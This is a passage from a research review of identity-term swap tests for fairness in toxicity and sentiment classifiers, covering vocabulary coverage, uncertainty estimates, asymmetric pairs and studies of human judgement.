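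Partial coverage can even increase a difference. Blindness gives the sentences with "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same score of 0.61. "Christian" was a held-out term, so its sentence keeps its score of 0.16. The difference between the Jewish and the Christian sentence is 0.45, nearly double the ordinary model's 0.24. A test with only the four listed terms gives a gap of zero, and adding "Christian" raises the average over all pairs to 0.18. The held-out results in the table probably miss this effect, since they seem to come from exchanging held-out terms only with one another. Logit pairing with λ = 5 avoids the problem in this sentence, scoring "Christian" at 0.14, like the others.

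If a developer trains and tests a model with the same list of identity terms, a low gap shows that the training worked on those terms. The gap is closer to a training error than to a test error, and it is weak evidence of how the model will handle the words that users write. The low average IU of Wang and colleagues' augmented models has the same limitation. A better test would hold out some words for each group from training, and preferably some whole groups.

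### When the training list is too short

In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to detect misogyny in English tweets with a method that limits the influence of 24 listed identity terms. They measured how often the model scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, using template sentences that contained "woman" or a synonym. Ordinary BERT did so 71.0% of the time, and BERT with the full list 78.1%. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the training list, the rate fell to 68.6%, below that of ordinary BERT.

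This measures accuracy on texts about a group, so it doesn't show what happened to IU. The method's results also varied a lot between training runs. Still, the drop fits Garg and colleagues' evidence that a remedy may not help with words missing from its list.

Attanasio and colleagues propose penalising the network for concentrating on a few words of any kind, which requires no list of identity terms during training. This remedy reached 80.1% on the same test, but it seldom lowered average IU when Wang and colleagues tried it on Civil Comments. Testers also still need a list to measure IU.

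*Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at LinkedIn that automatically expanded a list of ten word pairs, including "man" and "woman", "christian" and "jewish", and "trump" and "biden". The program uses word embeddings, vectors that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. For each word in a pair, it finds the ten nearest words, then combines the two sets into 100 candidate pairs. It then compares the 500 nearest neighbours of each word in a candidate pair and keeps the pair if the overlap is at least a quarter of the union, which requires at least 200 shared neighbours.

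The program found sensible pairs such as "muslim" and "christian", but it also paired "homosexual" with "homosexuality", "africa" with "zimbabwe", "she" with "person", and "guy" with "wife". Words that occur in similar contexts do not always name comparable groups or fit the same place in a sentence. Some of the gap measured with such pairs may come from bad grammar or a change of subject.

Wadhwa and colleagues used each list to make copies of the training texts with the identity terms swapped. They trained networks with these copies and tested every network on the longer list. The gaps are in percentage points.

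| Training | Wikipedia comments | Posts from a white supremacist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 6.71 |
| Augmentation with ten pairs | 0.86 | 5.73 |
| Augmentation with the expanded list | 0.45 | 3.10 |

Training on ten pairs barely changed the gap on the Wikipedia comments and reduced the gap on the forum posts by 15%. Training on the expanded list roughly halved both gaps, but that model had an advantage because it was trained and tested with the same list, including its odd pairs.

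### Five pronouns against 222 words

Wang and colleagues ran what looks like a direct test of how much IU depends on vocabulary. They cut their gender list from 222 words for each gender to five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she" and "her") and report that this had minimal impact.

However, Wang and colleagues used the short list in place of the long one only to identify biased predictions from explanation scores and to reduce bias by adding a training penalty on those scores. They still judged success at both tasks using fairness measures computed with all 222 words per gender. The experiment shows that explanation methods can work with an incomplete list, but not that average IU would be the same with five pronouns.

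The result is still encouraging. A penalty on a few pronouns improved fairness on a much longer list of terms, whereas in the held-out test of Garg and colleagues, a penalty on 35 terms barely helped with 15 others. One likely reason for the difference is that "she" and "woman" refer to the same group, while many of Garg's held-out terms name different groups from the training terms. Pronouns are also so common that they probably account for many of the swaps even with the full list.

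A researcher would test IU itself by computing it with both lists for the same model. The shorter list would change the copies, since "the actress said she was tired" would become "the actress said he was tired". It would also change the sample, dropping comments that mention a mother but have no pronoun and adding comments that contain both "he" and "wife", which would seem to name only men.

An invented example shows how much the sample could matter. Suppose that 60% of comments contain only pronouns and have an average IU of 0.30 points, while the other 40% contain only nouns such as "woman" and average 1.20. With the full list, average IU is

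$$0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 1.20 = 0.66,$$

which happens to be BERT's actual figure for gender on Civil Comments. With pronouns alone it would be 0.30, less than half, although the model had not changed.

### What longer lists add

The largest of these vocabularies, from Google, has 15,123 English identity terms. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, collected them from sources including United Nations statistics, Wikipedia and the glossaries of LGBTQ organisations. They compared the vocabulary with HolisticBias, an earlier list of 594 terms, and with the list of Dixon and colleagues.

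| Vocabulary | Size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | About 50 terms | Several categories, with terms not sorted by group |
| Wang and colleagues, gender list | 222 words per gender | Women and men |
| Czarnowska and colleagues | One or more terms for each of 51 groups | Seven categories, including age and disability |
| HolisticBias | 594 terms | 14 categories |
| Klu and Sethi | 15,123 terms | Race and nationality, religion, and sexual orientation and gender identity |

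A longer list of identity terms can still omit whole categories. Klu and Sethi's list has about 25 times as many terms as HolisticBias but no category for age or disability. Nine in ten of its entries are variants of other entries, such as plurals, common misspellings and combinations like "trans folks". Variants help a program find more of the comments that name a group, but they add few new groups to compare.

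A longer list of identity terms also contains more ambiguous words. Klu and Sethi mark each word that has a meaning unrelated to identity, such as "black" as a colour, and label terms as neutral or pejorative. They also tried to filter out the unrelated uses with an automatic check for whether the word described a person, but the filters made their program miss more identity terms. Matching words against the list without the filters agreed better with human labels.

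In one test, Klu and Sethi filled the same templates with HolisticBias terms and with terms from their own longer list, then measured the probability that BlenderBot, a small chatbot model, assigned to each sentence. Differences between terms for race and nationality were wider with the longer list. Some widening is expected, because each added term is another chance of an extreme value.

In another experiment, they kept the test list fixed and changed the training list. They trained toxicity classifiers to give the same result when an identity term was deleted, and counted flips on copies made with a short keyword list. Compared with the original model, the flip rate rose by 0.37 percentage points when the words deleted in training came from the keyword list, and by 0.08 points when they came from the large vocabulary. Better coverage in training therefore led to fewer flips, but neither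 version had a lower overall flip rate than the original model.

None of these studies measures the gap of one unchanged model with both a short and a long list. Wadhwa and colleagues report results only for their expanded list, and Klu and Sethi count flips only with the keywords. The closest comparison is between the gaps of 0.140 and 0.091 for the ordinary model of Garg and colleagues. As related evidence from other measures of bias, Orgad and Belinkov cite a 2021 study by Antoniak and Mimno, which found that different word lists can lead to different conclusions about bias.

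### Names and explicit terms

A name is usually a weaker signal of a group than an explicit term. Suppose a model scores a sentence about a woman 0.10 higher than the same sentence about a man. If it has learned that a name belongs to a woman with probability $p$, a simple assumption is that its score for the name is a weighted average:

$$f(\text{name}) = p \, f(\text{woman}) + (1-p) \, f(\text{man}).$$

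Two names with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ then differ in score by $0.10 \times |p_1 - p_2|$. The difference is 0.09 for a pair such as 0.95 and 0.05, but 0.04 for less distinctive names at 0.70 and 0.30. So two testers with different name lists could report IUs of 9 points and 4 points for the same bias.

Real names can also exaggerate a bias, because they carry associations with age, social class or a famous person. Using many names for each group helps if these associations differ from name to name, but not if all the names for one group sound younger than those for the other.

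Czarnowska and colleagues tested names and explicit terms as cues for gender on two sentiment classifiers. On the classifier that chooses between positive and negative, names gave no evidence of a difference between women and men (p = 0.87), but explicit terms showed a clear difference between gender groups (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). On the classifier that also has a neutral category, both kinds of cue showed a difference.

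A tester who had used only names would have found no unfairness in the two-way classifier. But comparing the results for names and explicit terms doesn't isolate the effect of the type of cue. The names covered two groups, while the explicit terms covered eight, including cisgender people, for whom the classifier did worst. Half the templates were different, and so were the statistical tests. A smaller p-value also doesn't mean a larger effect.

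The triage audit by Young and Matthews separated the cues more carefully. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender word produced a little over half the effect of changing both the word and the name. A test that changes only one kind of cue may therefore underestimate the effect in texts where several cues agree, as they do in most real records.

### Identities are not interchangeable

Names also can't signal membership in many groups. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, the computer scientist Angelina Wang (2025) recalls reviewers who asked for a name-based analysis of race to be repeated for disability, which no first name signals. Names that signal race nearly always signal gender too, so a study of race that uses only men's names measures something narrower than racial bias.

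More broadly, Wang criticises researchers for treating identity categories as interchangeable, as if changing the words turned a measure of racism into a measure of sexism or ageism. In one well-known benchmark, the developers took documented stereotypes, such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields", and applied each one to every group. This produced "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is not a recognised stereotype of Asians. A swap test produces similar sentences when its list of identity terms mixes categories.

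Angelina Wang also cites research showing that the language of hate speech varied more with the category attacked, such as race or gender, than with whether the target group was dominant or marginalised. This is a good argument for swapping identity terms only within a category. If people insult women and Muslims in different ways, replacing "women" with "Muslims" often creates a sentence unlike anything in the classifier's training data or in the text it will later classify.

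Even within one category, researchers have to choose which groups to include. In the United States, comparing Black and white people leaves out 11% of the population, while comparing men and women leaves out 1–2%. Wang and colleagues calculated average IU for race by comparing Black and white people, so their figure doesn't cover Asian or multiracial people. In India, caste may matter more than race or gender.

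Experiments on age must also choose where to divide the groups. Angelina Wang criticises an evaluation of language models that compares people over 60 with younger people, although age protections in American employment law start at 40. If a model disadvantages everyone over 40, this comparison counts disadvantaged people aged 40 to 60 as "younger", which makes the measured difference smaller.

Wang doesn't conclude that every category needs its own methods. A measure of the wage gap between men and women may also work well for disabled workers, but researchers who transfer a measure should explain why it makes sense for the new category. For a swap test, this means justifying the groups and the replacement rule for each category separately.

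### Reporting uncertainty over the vocabulary

Most studies treat the identity vocabulary as fixed, so any error margin they give reflects only the choice of texts. If the words are a sample from a larger set, as first names always are, a tester can also estimate how much the result depends on which words were sampled.

The simplest method is to leave out one term at a time and recompute the result. The table shows this for the five sentences from Garg and colleagues, using the average absolute difference over all pairs of terms.

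| Term left out | Ordinary model | Augmented model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| "Gay" | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| "Straight" | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| "Jewish" | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| "Muslim" | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| "Christian" | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Removing "gay" from the identity vocabulary lowers the ordinary model's gap from 0.47 to 0.26. Removing any other word changes it by less than 0.10. So nearly half of the measured unfairness depends on one word, which the average alone does not show.

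The same figures give a standard error, through a method known as the jackknife. If $\theta_i$ is the result without term $i$, $\bar\theta$ is the mean of these results and $n$ is the number of terms, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^2}.$$

For the ordinary model, the squared deviations add up to 0.055, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.055} \approx 0.21$. The gap of 0.47 is therefore a very rough estimate, as one would expect from five words in one sentence.

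The comparison between the models is much more precise. The difference of 0.12 has a standard error of only 0.04 because both models react strongly to "gay", and most of that reaction cancels out in the subtraction. A tester who compares models should use the same terms for all of them and calculate the uncertainty of the difference directly. Comparing average IUs from studies with different term lists doesn't have this advantage.

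When each group has many words, the tester can use the bootstrap. To compare 20 women's names with 20 men's names, a computer draws 20 names from each list at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average IU. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. The method needs a correction if every term can replace every other, as in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, because a repeated word would form a pair with itself and contribute a difference of zero. With five terms, this would happen in a fifth of the pairs and reduce the average gap from 0.47 to about 0.37.

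Uncertainty from the words adds to uncertainty from the texts, approximately as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{texts}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{words}}^2.$$

Suppose the texts contribute a standard error of 0.1 points and the words 0.5. The total is 0.51, and quadrupling the number of texts would reduce it only to 0.50, so a tester should look for more words instead.

Resampling is less appropriate for a closed list because, if the test concerns only "he" and "she", there is no larger set of words to generalise to. For an open list, the interval applies only to words like those already on it. Garg's 35 training terms could have produced a narrow interval around zero for the model trained with blindness, even though the gap on the held-out terms was 0.090.

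## Studies of human judgement: when should a swap leave the prediction unchanged?

Individual unfairness (IU) counts every difference it detects as unfair, but for some pairs a difference is correct. No calculation on the classifier's scores can identify those pairs, so someone has to read both versions and decide.

### Asymmetric pairs

In an asymmetric pair, the two versions deserve different predictions. The standard example, from Garg and colleagues, is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Internet users often use "gay" as an insult but not "straight", so a good toxicity classifier should score the first sentence higher. A pair can also be asymmetric when the comment relies on a stereotype that exists for only one of the groups. A classifier that scores both versions the same must either flag the harmless one or miss the insult, and missing the insult harms the group it targets.

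To avoid most of these pairs, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that raters had labelled non-toxic. Suppose a sentence is an insult with one of their 35 training terms and harmless with the other 34. All 34 copies of the insult deserve a lower score than the original, whereas 33 of the 34 copies of a harmless version deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues also expect people to apply a stereotype mostly to the group it is about, so the version in real data is usually the toxic one.

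The heuristic has exceptions. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" can become toxic when the swap changes the phrase to "white power". Garg and colleagues also doubt that the heuristic would work for sentiment analysis, where asymmetric pairs may not be as closely tied to one label.

Their error analysis shows that equalising scores can make a network miss toxic comments. The equalised network, trained with the strongest logit pairing, missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric copy and that none of the 20 did. If the 27 had been scattered at random over all 103 comments, the chance that none would fall among the 20 is about one in a thousand.

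Asymmetric pairs explain part of the loss, but not most of it. Without them, the equalised network still missed 56 comments that the ordinary one caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one missed. It also passed more harmless comments, so much of the remaining loss may come from flagging fewer comments overall.

### Restricting the swaps

One reply is that the tester can leave out the asymmetric copies. This loses little data when it is clear which copies are asymmetric. Young and Matthews excluded complaints tied to the patient's sex, such as those related to pregnancy, from their gender swaps and lost only 22 cases.

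Testing only non-toxic texts is a bigger problem in moderation, because it ignores how the classifier treats abuse. Such a test would not have revealed that two of the models tested by Wang and Song tend to overlook hatred of women. Wang and Song also asked the models to explain each verdict. In 30 sentence patterns, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught other versions. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement about women as personal or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for another version cited a protected group. For example, it attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic lowered Hy4's excess miss rate for women from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change within the margin of error.

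Some of these pairs may be asymmetric. The HateCheck test set gives "I really am just going to murder that woman" the same label as the version with "that trans person". But "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A reader could reasonably see hatred of a group only in the second, even though a moderator should remove both threats. Wang and Song take HateCheck's labels as the standard, so some of the differences in their figures may be defensible.

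Restricting the swaps during training may not protect asymmetric pairs either. Garg and colleagues applied logit pairing only to non-toxic comments, but the token fairness gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network uses the same word vectors for both kinds of comment, and logit pairing makes the identity terms' vectors very similar.

*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes a filter that works on both toxic and non-toxic texts. Like the likelihood filter in the Dutch study, it keeps a copy only if a language model assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. A stereotype should be most probable with the group it concerns, so the filter drops copies that apply it to another group. However, probability measures how common a sentence is, not how harmful. The filter can also accept a swap in one direction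 and reject it in the other. If "That's so gay" is more common than "That's so straight", the filter rejects the swap from "gay" to "straight" but accepts the reverse.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for using non-toxic texts. The researchers took 200 comments about Islam that at most 10% of raters had found toxic. They made one set of copies by replacing listed words with Christian equivalents and another by asking a language model to rewrite each comment so that it was no longer about Muslims. Three of the researchers then judged whether each copy deserved the same label as the original, and agreed that all the word-list copies and 96.3% of the rewritten ones did.

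Other faults were much more common. When Fryer and colleagues also required fluent language, a similar meaning and no remaining reference to Islam, 84.5% of the word-list copies and 62.3% of the rewritten ones passed. Perspective gave the copies that passed lower toxicity scores than the originals, by an average of 0.08 for word lists and 0.15 for rewriting. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective reacts to religion in general. Swapping one religion for another can't detect that reaction, so a stricter rule about which swaps count can hide a real bias.

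### Which pairs crowd workers would treat alike

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) put the question to crowd workers. They first made 100,000 pairs from Civil Comments in three ways:

- *Word replacement* exchanged terms from long lists for each group (42,500 pairs).
- *Style transfer* used one model to blank out the words that signalled a group and another to fill the blanks for a different group (42,500 pairs).
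- *GPT-3*, an early large language model, rewrote comments or corrected the grammar and logic of word-list copies (15,000 pairs).

The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment in a pair but keep the other. They could answer that the two should always be treated alike, that deleting the first was easier to justify, that deleting the second was easier to justify, or that deleting either one alone was acceptable. The second and third answers record the direction of the difference between the comments, which IU does not.

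Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs, which all swapped male and female, Black and white, or Christian and Muslim. For this test, word replacement used Garg and colleagues' shorter list. The table shows how often workers wanted equal treatment.

| How the copy was made | Share of answers | Share of pairs with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
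| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

A majority favoured equal treatment for nearly all pairs, with the highest share for religion (97.9%) and the lowest for race (92.9%). These majority verdicts hide some disagreement, since about one in seven individual answers went the other way.

Support for equal treatment was lower in a second test of 500 pairs drawn at random from the full pool, with 70.9% of answers and 78.8% of majorities in favour. The workers had to predict what the average American would say, but that wording hardly explains the drop, since the same question about the first 720 pairs had produced majorities for equal treatment on at least 95% of pairs with each method.

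A more likely reason is that the pool includes swaps between categories, for example from gender to religion. One such swap replaced "boys" with "Hindus" in "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" Workers often said the two texts in such a pair should not be treated equally, because the identity term can make a question sound mocking. This supports Angelina Wang's view that identity categories are not interchangeable.

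A few invalid pairs can raise average IU considerably. Suppose a classifier gives both versions the same score in every pair that workers accepted, and correctly scores them 0.50 (50 points) apart in every pair they rejected. If workers rejected 2.5% of pairs, as with word replacement, average IU is $0.025 \times 50 = 1.25$ points. If they rejected 21.2%, as in the random sample, it is 10.6 points. BERT's averages on Civil Comments range from 0.66 to 3.17, so a faultless classifier could appear less fair than BERT.

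Dorner and colleagues then used 5,490 labelled pairs to train a filter that predicts which pairs workers would reject. The labels were noisy, since most pairs had been judged by only one worker each. They collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that both the worker and the filter had accepted, and the majority rejected 47% of them. After retraining on the corrected labels, the filter identified only 28.6% of the rejected pairs in the test sample and wrongly discarded 4.5% of the accepted ones.

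Finally, they trained toxicity classifiers with logit pairing and tested them on the pairs that workers had accepted. An ordinary classifier gave both versions the same decision in 82.1% of pairs. Training on the whole pool raised this to 96.5%, and training on the pool filtered using the workers' answers raised it to 97.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Both kinds of training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.2% to 85.9%. Filtering therefore made almost no measurable difference, but the fairness test left out the rejected pairs, so it couldn't show whether filtering helped the classifier give their two versions different decisions.

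### Comparing the measure with perceived bias

Krishna and colleagues asked crowd workers about single predictions instead of pairs. They selected 900 misclassified texts from each of two datasets, one of biographies labelled by occupation and one of online comments labelled for toxicity. At least three workers saw each text with the model's prediction and said whether the prediction seemed biased by gender. To illustrate bias, the instructions included a biography of a woman with 25 years in data analytics whom the model had classified as a nurse.

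Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43 for occupations and 0.47 for toxicity (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Krishna and colleagues then correlated the majority answers with the swap-based measure and with several versions of their own sensitivity measure.

| Measure | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Swap-based measure | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity to listed gender words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
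| Sensitivity to words that predict gender | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| The same, weighted by the words' vectors | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The sensitivity measure did better, but its advantage seems to come mainly from the choice of words. When it used a list of gender words, its correlations were almost the same as those of the swaps. The larger gains came when a second classifier identified words that predict gender in the dataset. These can include words such as "volleyball", which a swap test leaves unchanged.

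These results are weak evidence against swap tests, because the workers judged whether a wrong prediction matched a stereotype and never saw the prediction for the swapped text. If a model classifies a dentist as a nurse whichever pronoun the biography contains, the error may look sexist when the dentist is a woman, but the swap-based measure is zero. The correlations also cover only misclassified texts, so they don't show how well either measure would match people's views of ordinary predictions.

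Wang and colleagues instead used IU as the standard for judging the annotators. They chose 48 correct predictions about comments that mention race, half from BERT and half from the smaller Qwen3 model. Annotators saw explanations that marked how much each word contributed to a prediction, then rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

The ratings correlated with IU at 0.43 when the explanation came from a version of occlusion, which blanks out words. They correlated at only 0.12 with a gradient-based explanation that the annotators found easier to interpret. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 examples. If each example is treated as one independent observation, the 95% interval for the 0.43 correlation is roughly 0.17 to 0.64. The study tests whether explanations help people find predictions with a high IU. It can't validate IU because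 it uses IU as the correct measure.

Language models did poorly as judges in the same study. The 86 predictions that Qwen3 flagged as biased had a lower average IU than the rest. All 86 were predictions that a comment was toxic, so Qwen3 may have been judging whether the prediction looked prejudiced, as Krishna's workers did, rather than whether it would change with the group. When Wang and colleagues instead prompted it for the five words that best explained each prediction, the average IU was 3.55 for predictions where it listed an identity term and 1.49 for the others.

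The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, but it flagged a tenth of all predictions, and these accounted for only about 17% of the total IU. The half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores accounted for 98%.

### How the choice of metric changes the preferred model

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose a toxicity classifier for an imaginary social media platform. The candidates were three versions of BERT. Model A was trained in the ordinary way, B for individual fairness and C for group fairness. The practitioners first saw accuracy figures, then accuracy on comments about minority groups, then four sentences with different identity terms, and finally ran ten tests of their own. After each stage they chose the model they would deploy.

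| What they had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with swapped terms | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At each of the first three stages, the most popular model was the one trained for what the display emphasised. But B and C hardly differed overall. B made the same decision across identity terms for 73.6% of comments and C for 72.3%, and their accuracy on minority groups differed from their overall accuracy by 4.5 and 4.6 points respectively. The switch from C to B therefore reflects the examples and figures on the screen more than any difference between the models. Everyone saw the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate each display's effect from the effects of earlier ones.

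People who chose B after seeing the swapped sentences said that identity terms shouldn't change the classification. The seven who chose A accepted that the terms could change it, and some considered the sentences toxic.

The practitioners ran 97 swaps with sentences or terms they had chosen themselves. Ashktorab and colleagues found no asymmetric pairs among them. The practitioners' sentences were clearly toxic or clearly harmless, and the researchers recommend that fairness tools prompt users to try asymmetric cases.

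### Whose judgement the studies sample

Ratings like those of Dorner and colleagues can show that a test contains pairs for which most raters want equal treatment, and ratings like those of Krishna and colleagues can show that a high value tends to accompany perceived bias. Neither can show that the raters are right. If most raters don't recognise a slur against a small group, they will accept a pair that someone from the group would reject.

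Both studies used crowd workers in the United States. Fryer's three raters were white citizens of Western countries, who acknowledge that this may have influenced which replacements they considered neutral. Garg and colleagues relied on one member of their own team, and Ashktorab and colleagues recruited from four American institutions. None of these studies chose raters because they belonged to the groups named in the texts.

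Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications. They recommend asking the people affected by a system and experts in its field, and asking again as language changes. They also suggest alternatives to the majority vote, such as requiring equal treatment whenever at least one participant asks for it. With nine raters, of whom about 85% typically favour equal treatment, that rule would require it for almost every pair. This would strongly protect people whose harmless comments a classifier flags because of an identity term. But a single vote would also be enough to require equal treatment for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", and the test would then penalise a classifier for recognising the insult.
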